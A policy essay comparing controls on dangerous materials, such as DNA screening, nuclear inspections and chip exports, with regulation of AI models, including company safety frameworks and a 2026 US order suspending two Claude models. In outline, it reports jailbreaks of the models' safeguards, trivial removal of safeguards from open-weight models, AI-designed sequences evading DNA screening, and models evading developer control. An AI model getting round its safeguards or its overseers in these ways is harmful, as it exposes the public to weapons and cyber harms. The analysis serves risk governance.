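The United States already requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens to register, and the FBI checks the people who handle them. A few hundred organisations are registered, so inspectors can visit them all. Rules about research apply much more widely. A policy dated 20 July 2026 bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways and have serious consequences for society. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, institutions must now assess all their life-sciences research for these risks, including projects that nobody had thought dangerous. They must also train researchers every year and monitor some research that has no federal funding.

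The earlier policy relied mainly on lists of pathogens. A list is easy to apply, but it has the same completeness problem because it misses anything that isn't on it. The new criterion covers any biological agent, but it means more paperwork for biologists with harmless projects.

Neither kind of rule would reveal a private laboratory whose owner never registered or applied for a grant. Such a laboratory might look like any other from the outside, because work on harmless and dangerous viruses uses much of the same equipment. Limits on laboratory access are therefore the hardest of the three pathway controls to enforce against someone determined to hide.

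### Uranium and plutonium

Physical chokepoints work best for nuclear material. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either requires large, specialised plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has agreements with about 190 countries to check that they do not divert material from peaceful uses. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. For material that a country could turn into a weapon with little further processing, the agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month.

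The system has political gaps. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at sites they offer. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Iraq was a member, but inspectors learned the scale of its secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many governments then agreed to give inspectors more power to look for undeclared sites.

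Monitoring also depends on continued access. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly weapons grade. Inspectors had repeatedly measured this stockpile, but for months after the attack they could not say where all of it was.

### Chips, and copies of models

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. This gives governments an unusually narrow chokepoint for AI itself. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

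Chips are much harder to track once they leave the factory, because they are small and valuable and there are millions of them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in the previous year. Companies can also rent computing power in another country instead of importing chips. Governments loosen the rules too. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which earlier rules had kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

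Chip controls are much better at preventing people from training a model than from using one. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has a million advanced chips, that training a leading model takes 100,000 of them, and that running a copy takes eight. If inspectors could account for 99.9% of the chips, the missing 1,000 would be 1% of what a secret training run would need, but they could run 125 copies of a published model.

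A company that hosts its own model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and decide who gets a capability. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic also withholds protein design and other research biology from general users of its most capable model. Such restrictions deprive some scientists of a useful tool. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, recommends tiers of access so that legitimate researchers can still reach the most sensitive data.

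Open-weight models undo most of this control. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says her team tested several and found them "quite comparable" to frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". The developer of such a model cannot see what people ask it or cut off their access. A regulator can act only before release, and needs the cooperation of every country with a capable developer. According to ChinaTalk, China's AI industry is harder to govern through safeguards on models because more of it is open-source. Restrictions on the best hosted models may therefore work only until open-weight models catch up.

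### Do physical chokepoints work however good AI becomes?

An attacker with a perfect plan still needs materials. If a supplier refuses to ship the DNA, it doesn't matter whether the design came from a student, a state laboratory or the most capable AI, so a government doesn't need to predict what next year's models will be able to do. A chokepoint like this also eases the completeness problem, because it blocks every route that passes through it, including routes no analyst has listed.

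This argument is strongest for nuclear material, since no software can change how much enriched uranium is in a container. It is weaker for DNA, which is also shipped physically, because the supplier has to recognise that an order is dangerous, and AI can make that harder. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used open-source protein-design software to produce variants of dangerous sequences that screening tools did not reliably catch. The researchers then patched the gap. Suppliers and model developers could repeat this cycle many times, so DNA screening will have to keep improving to remain effective as AI gets better.

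Technology can also remove a chokepoint. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that researchers chemically synthesised a virus in 2002. Before then, an attacker needed a sample from nature or from a freezer, so locking freezers offered more protection. Benchtop synthesizers could now make controls on DNA suppliers less useful too, unless the machines themselves screen every job. The same has happened in the nuclear industry, where modern enrichment plants are much smaller than the first ones and so easier to hide.

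States can avoid many chokepoints by owning the facilities involved. A government with its own synthesis laboratory or enrichment plant does not have to persuade a supplier to sell to it, and it may also control the inspectors.

Other harms have no physical bottleneck. An attack on a power grid's software needs a computer and a connection, and a forged message that alarms a nuclear-armed government needs little more. Defenders can still protect the targets, for example by keeping manual controls at power stations, but they would have to protect thousands of sites. For these harms, one control on a capable AI model could replace many local defences if the model isn't open-weight.

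### RAND's nine safeguards

Each control misses somebody, so analysts often recommend several at once. In August 2026, RAND (2026) published a strategy, with Guerra as lead author, that includes nine safeguards against AI-enabled biological attacks. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of products and customers. Two are meant to detect misuse, by monitoring how AI models are used in real time and by sharing warning signs among companies and governments. The other three are early warning, attribution (finding out who was responsible) and rapid response to outbreaks, all of which might deter an attacker who expects to fail or be caught.

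The strategy treats lone attackers and states differently. Someone with little money or training may give up if he cannot get the information or materials. A state programme can usually get both, so it is better to try to persuade its leaders that an attack would fail or bring retaliation. ScholarPeer reports that the team compared six types of attacker and found that ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, while the reverse is true of states. A wealthy group that did not fear punishment would presumably be the hardest to stop by either method.

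Safeguards that stop only lone attackers may still block much of the danger that AI adds, since states can already hire biologists.

Warning signs are more useful when combined. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that questions to several AI models and enquiries to several suppliers may each look innocent to the company that receives them, but form a recognisable pattern when the records are put together. No single company can combine these records, and doing so would require firms to share information about customers who have done nothing wrong, which many of those customers would resent.

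Nine safeguards may offer less protection than they seem to, because some could fail together. If each one independently stopped 30% of attackers, about 4% would get past all nine. But attackers with a good open-weight model might avoid all three restrictions on access and the monitoring of AI use. They would then face only five safeguards, and about 17% of them would get through. The reactor backups that shared a defect had the same problem. RAND's list includes safeguards for open models, but Guerra doubts that anyone will make them tamper-resistant.

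ScholarPeer adds that the hardest safeguards would take more than four years to build and that several weaken if the United States acts alone. The strategy also covers only events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra puts confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, so the threshold is around 70 million, and an attack that killed a million people would fall far below it. Time published a related complaint that AI companies concentrate on the lone attacker with a virus and neglect states, terrorist groups and other weapons. Building a chemical weapon involves different steps, so safeguards designed for pandemics may not block it.

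### Are pathway controls politically easier?

The best evidence for this is an open letter of June 2026 asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with national security experts and scientists, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a statement by one of the letter's two organisers. The signatories warned that AI might erode the "knowledge barriers" that had kept biological weapons from bad actors. They also asked for records of orders, so that investigators could trace a dangerous sequence to its buyer.

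The open letter supporting mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening describes itself as "a rare moment of agreement", according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) lists among the signatories Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. People who think AI will change little can still want DNA companies to check their customers.

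The letter was easy for AI companies to sign because it asked Congress to regulate a different industry, and screening costs them almost nothing. But two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains why a company like his would want regulation. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale, and a competitor that skips it may win the order. A law that applied to every supplier would remove this disadvantage. It might also suit large suppliers, which can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists the risk that industry could capture the regulator.

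Agreement has not yet produced a law. The Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced a screening bill, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The Democrat Amy Klobuchar supports it, and the House of Representatives has a narrower bill, also with sponsors from both parties. The June letter asked Congress to act that session, but both bills were still pending in mid-November, when NTI called for a combined version early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

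The United States took eight years after the 2002 virus synthesis to issue voluntary guidance on screening, and another 16 years to issue the November policy. A future president can revise that policy without asking Congress. Both parties and much of the affected industry supported these measures, so even a "politically easier" approach can be hard to carry out.

The usual comparison is also unfair to AI regulation because it sets DNA screening, probably the most popular pathway control, against a ban on superintelligence, one of the most drastic proposals for AI. Mandatory screening may well have better prospects than the Sanders–Casar bill, but this does not show that pathway controls in general are easier to pass. A law requiring every private biology laboratory to admit inspectors would face much more opposition than one requiring AI companies to publish their test results.

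### What the treaties show

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit the spread, though American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged many governments. This suggests that countries will accept intrusive inspections of a dangerous material, even when the rules favour the states that already have it.

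The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons and has nearly 190 members. But it has no inspectorate, and its annual budget of about $1.5 million would not have paid for the Active Site trial. The Soviet Union joined and then violated it with a huge secret weapons programme. An accident at a Soviet military facility in 1979 killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat for years. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and worried that they would expose its companies' secrets.

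Both treaties concern particular weapons, so a focus on one pathway cannot explain why governments agreed to inspections under only one of them. The difference probably arises largely from what inspectors would look for. A nuclear weapons programme needs kilograms of unusual material, whereas biologists work with living things that multiply and with equipment that has many innocent uses. An agreement on AI would be easier to verify if it covered large clusters of chips rather than algorithms or copies of models.

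Being able to see a weapon does not guarantee an agreement to limit it either, because governments also have to want a limit. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, even though satellites can still count missile silos.

ChinaTalk argues that DNA screening would suit talks between the United States and China, because neither has a strong reason to oppose it and neither would have to give up an advantage in AI. Market pressure might also help. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers. Suppliers without such customers would have less reason to adopt them, and a cautious attacker would prefer those suppliers.

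### The cost of many regimes

Suppose that guarding ten pathways takes ten regulators at $200 million a year each, while one AI regulator costs $500 million a year. On these invented figures, the ten regulators together cost four times as much. They would also need ten sets of experts and ten laws, and attackers could still switch to an eleventh pathway.

But some of the ten regimes already exist. Governments would pay for nuclear inspections, disease surveillance and laboratory safety even without AI, so a fair comparison includes only the extra spending that AI makes necessary. These regimes also have benefits unrelated to AI. If DNA screening prevented an average of 100 deaths a year, and AI would have played a part in 30 of them, counting only those 30 would miss 70% of the screening's value.

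The regulator's budget may also be the smallest part of the cost of regulating AI. If AI added $1 trillion a year to the world economy and licensing prevented 1% of that gain, the loss would be $10 billion a year, five times the combined budgets of the ten pathway regulators. A lighter rule, such as a requirement to report test results, would cost far less but also prevent less harm.

Pathway controls also create hidden work, which often falls on the same people. Esvelt expects the DNA policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers at research institutions. These institutions had received the new rules on high-risk research less than four months earlier. Two agencies that write rules separately can each consider their own demands reasonable without noticing that one small office has to meet both.

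The cheaper approach therefore depends on how many pathways a government wants to cover. DNA screening covers many biological routes at modest cost, so it makes sense to begin there even for someone who also wants to license AI. Rules for further pathways will probably cost more and protect less, as regulators move from a few hundred suppliers to many thousands of laboratories or to every computer that helps to run a power grid. At some point, another rule for a single pathway would cost more than a rule for the AI models that several of the remaining pathways share. Widespread open-weight models would delay that point by making the AI rule less effective.

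## How do current laws and company policies combine the two?

Most existing rules for advanced AI mix the two approaches. They put duties on the developer of a general-purpose model, whatever people use it for, but they define the danger by naming a few routes to harm. The developer therefore has to assess the same model separately for each named route.

### The European and Californian laws

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative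 effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights" or society as a whole, if those effects can spread at scale. The definition doesn't mention any weapon or set a number of deaths.

The pathways appear in the Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
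- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Besides these four risks, signatories must look for other systemic risks that their own models might pose. They write scenarios for each risk, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and send the resulting framework to the EU's AI Office.

California took a narrower approach with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles one of the disputes that Ball and Ramakrishnan foresaw. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", including the risk from models they use only internally. The state cannot refuse to license a model, but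 it can seek a fine of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
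- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something without that oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties is low compared with the 10,000 deaths in Righetti's model of epidemics or the million in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, but the law is much stricter about which routes to those casualties count. If a hacker directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital's computers and 60 patients died, then on a plain reading the attack would fall outside the law's definition because a human supervised it, though it would count if the model had acted alone.

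Some proposals for a federal law have longer lists. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would add explosives, manipulation and the automation of AI research.

| | EU Act and Code | SB 53 | ARI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million a year on training |
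| Weapons | CBRN | CBRN | CBRN and explosives |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, if the model evades control | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Automated AI research | As a possible source of loss of control | No | Yes |

### From a threat scenario to a release

Both laws rely on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. In a typical framework, the developer describes a threat scenario and chooses a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that calls for stronger safeguards. It then tests the model against the threshold, adds safeguards if necessary and decides whether to release the model. The early steps are pathway analysis, but the release decision applies to the whole model.

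Anthropic went through all five steps in May 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a scenario in which people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, try to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. After consulting biosecurity specialists, the company concluded that such projects require a lot of knowledge and skill, fail easily and often have a bottleneck. A model would do most of its harm by advising an attacker through many conversations over a long period. Anthropic kept the detailed scenarios private to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them.

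The capability threshold followed from the scenario. A model would reach the threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with this background in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons.

The tests did not settle whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below it to need only the ordinary protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on some tasks that stand in for dangerous work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved less and did not come close to the threshold.

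For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, AI models that read requests and answers as they occur and block a narrow range of harmful information. To train them, staff described prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, then generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get past a model's defences on a whole class of questions. An attacker would gain little from extracting one widely available fact but could use a universal jailbreak to get months of advice.

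Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who reported jailbreaks and exempted vetted organisations from some of the blocking. More than 100 security controls protected the model's parameters from theft. For example, limits on outgoing data slowed the copying of such large files, which gave security staff more time to notice a theft. These controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, so they offered less assurance against a determined government.

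Anthropic then concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next, stricter level of protection, and released the model. Someone using it to write a letter or a computer program would seldom notice the change.

### When the tests are inconclusive

Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below it. The policy therefore did not require proof that Opus 4 was dangerous. Anthropic could remove the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

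Like licensing, this rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, but a developer that cannot meet it has to add protections rather than keep the model off the market. An inconclusive result like that of the Active Site trial would probably lead to more classifiers. If those turned out to be unnecessary, they would use some computing power and frustrate some biologists, which is a small harm compared with a possible epidemic.

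The rule is only this easy to follow when the stronger safeguards exist. If a company cannot rule out needing protections that nobody knows how to provide, it can comply only by stopping development. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped that pledge. An Anthropic executive told Time that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

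### A threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns AI doubling the rate of AI progress, wording that the company clarified in April 2026. The threshold isn't tied to a single pathway, and a model could cross it even if it can't provide any information about weapons. The worry is that faster progress could bring many dangers closer at once, including some that nobody has listed.

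In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR objected that a staff survey had too few respondents and too few precise questions, and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research before it could do the whole job.

From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate, based on an index combining the models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers still directed the work.

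Employees using the most capable internal model said that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. This is much higher than 1.9, partly because the newest model was in use for only a small part of the year. People may also overestimate their gains, or spend the extra effort on work that improves the models only slightly.

Even this unusually detailed assessment does not show clearly whether progress has doubled, since the interval runs from well below a doubling to well above it. It is also hard for others to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the difficulty, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group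 says*, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a road map" for going faster. Anyone worried about a race between developers should take this argument seriously, though withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that, from her reading, Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

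On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published both reports, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if a company observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

A biological threshold gives a developer a rough idea of what to block. Blocking is much less useful against faster AI research, because the main user is the developer itself, doing its ordinary work. The safeguards have to restrict the company's own conduct, for example through closer monitoring of its AI agents, outside inspection or a slower pace. ARI proposes that developers file confidential quarterly reports on the automation of their research and report any major change within four business days. These reports would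 help a government follow the speed-up, but officials would still have to decide what speed is too fast.

### How good are the companies' frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

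They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could therefore triple the median score by copying commitments that their competitors have already made. Governance scores could rise the most this way, probably because companies can borrow practices such as internal audits from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies have less to copy in risk analysis, where the best practices combined scored only 39%.

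Stelling and colleagues want companies to model how each risk could lead to harm, then use the model to justify their thresholds and safeguards. A company would state the greatest risk it will accept as a probability and a severity. It would then choose a measurable sign of danger and a measurable level of protection, and explain why that protection keeps the risk below the limit. Righetti used the same chain of reasoning to turn a laboratory success rate into expected deaths.

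Most of the frameworks have gaps. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Anthropic's phrase "significantly assist" is similarly vague, since one reader might consider a 20% increase in a beginner's chance of success significant, while another might require a fivefold increase. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, because they concentrated on familiar categories such as CBRN weapons and hacking. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do.

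The scores measure written commitments, not conduct, so a careful company with a short document would score badly, and a careless one could improve its score by writing more. Nuclear power is also a demanding comparison, since that industry has had decades to develop its methods. But the vague wording is a problem whatever the score, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise to do what is "appropriate".

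SB 53 may even encourage vague frameworks, because a company that skips a test has probably violated its framework only if it promised to run that test, rather than to "consider" testing. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The maximum fine is also only 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

Companies can rewrite their frameworks too. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, less than three years after the first version. Some revisions reflect new knowledge, and a company that could never change its policy would be stuck with its early mistakes. But a company can also drop a commitment because its competitors have not made it. Anthropic removed its pause pledge partly for that reason.

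ARI wants the government to check separately whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Companies would still give technical advice, but a regulator would set minimum standards and could not lower them below the previous level of public safety. This would solve much of the problem of companies writing their own rules if the regulator could hire people who understand the models as well as the developers do.

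### A hacking concern and a worldwide shutdown

In June 2026, the American government restricted two whole models because of a concern about one pathway. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

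Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

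Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

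The department had never used these powers this way. It treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

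People disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Public reports cited by Mayer Brown described it as giving access to unrestricted hacking abilities, including the discovery of unknown flaws. Anthropic replied that every other model it tried, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost no extra help. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government's letter included no details that would let outsiders test it. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent legal process. It warned that if such a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, almost no developer could release a new model.

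The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and tell the government about malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

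For 18 days, people could not use Fable even for translation or tax advice because of a worry about hacking. An export control restricts who may have an item, so it is poorly suited to restricting what people ask a model to do. A classifier is narrower, but only the developer could build one, and the threat of a continued shutdown gave Anthropic a strong reason to build it quickly.

ARI's proposal includes a more limited emergency power. The government could halt a dangerous model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. They would also need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The June order arrived on a Friday afternoon, so under this rule it would have expired on Monday unless the government had gone to court. These limits would protect developers from weak or secret accusations, but the "imminent" requirement could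 cause the same delay as in the bill Anthropic circulated in Congress.

### Harms outside the lists

A rule that combines the two approaches can cover every large model and still miss a route to mass deaths. California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. Both laws would therefore probably miss a faulty AI warning system that led a president to launch nuclear missiles, even though nuclear war could kill far more people than most of the harms they list. SB 53 also does not cover gradual loss of control, because the harm must come from a single incident.

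The EU's broader definition could cover more of these unlisted harms, since signatories of the Code have to search for risks beyond the four it names. But this duty is hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a company tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, but has no obvious way to judge whether the company thought hard enough about everything else. ARI would let regulators add new categories of risk and require examiners to report imminent dangers that the existing rules don't address, which would help once somebody had noticed the danger.

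Regulators could make the search for a new model's risks easier to check by using capture-recapture, the method ecologists use to estimate fish populations. They would compare two separate lists of the model's risks, one of them from outside the company. If the lists overlapped little, both searches probably missed many risks, which would give the regulator a concrete reason to demand a longer search.
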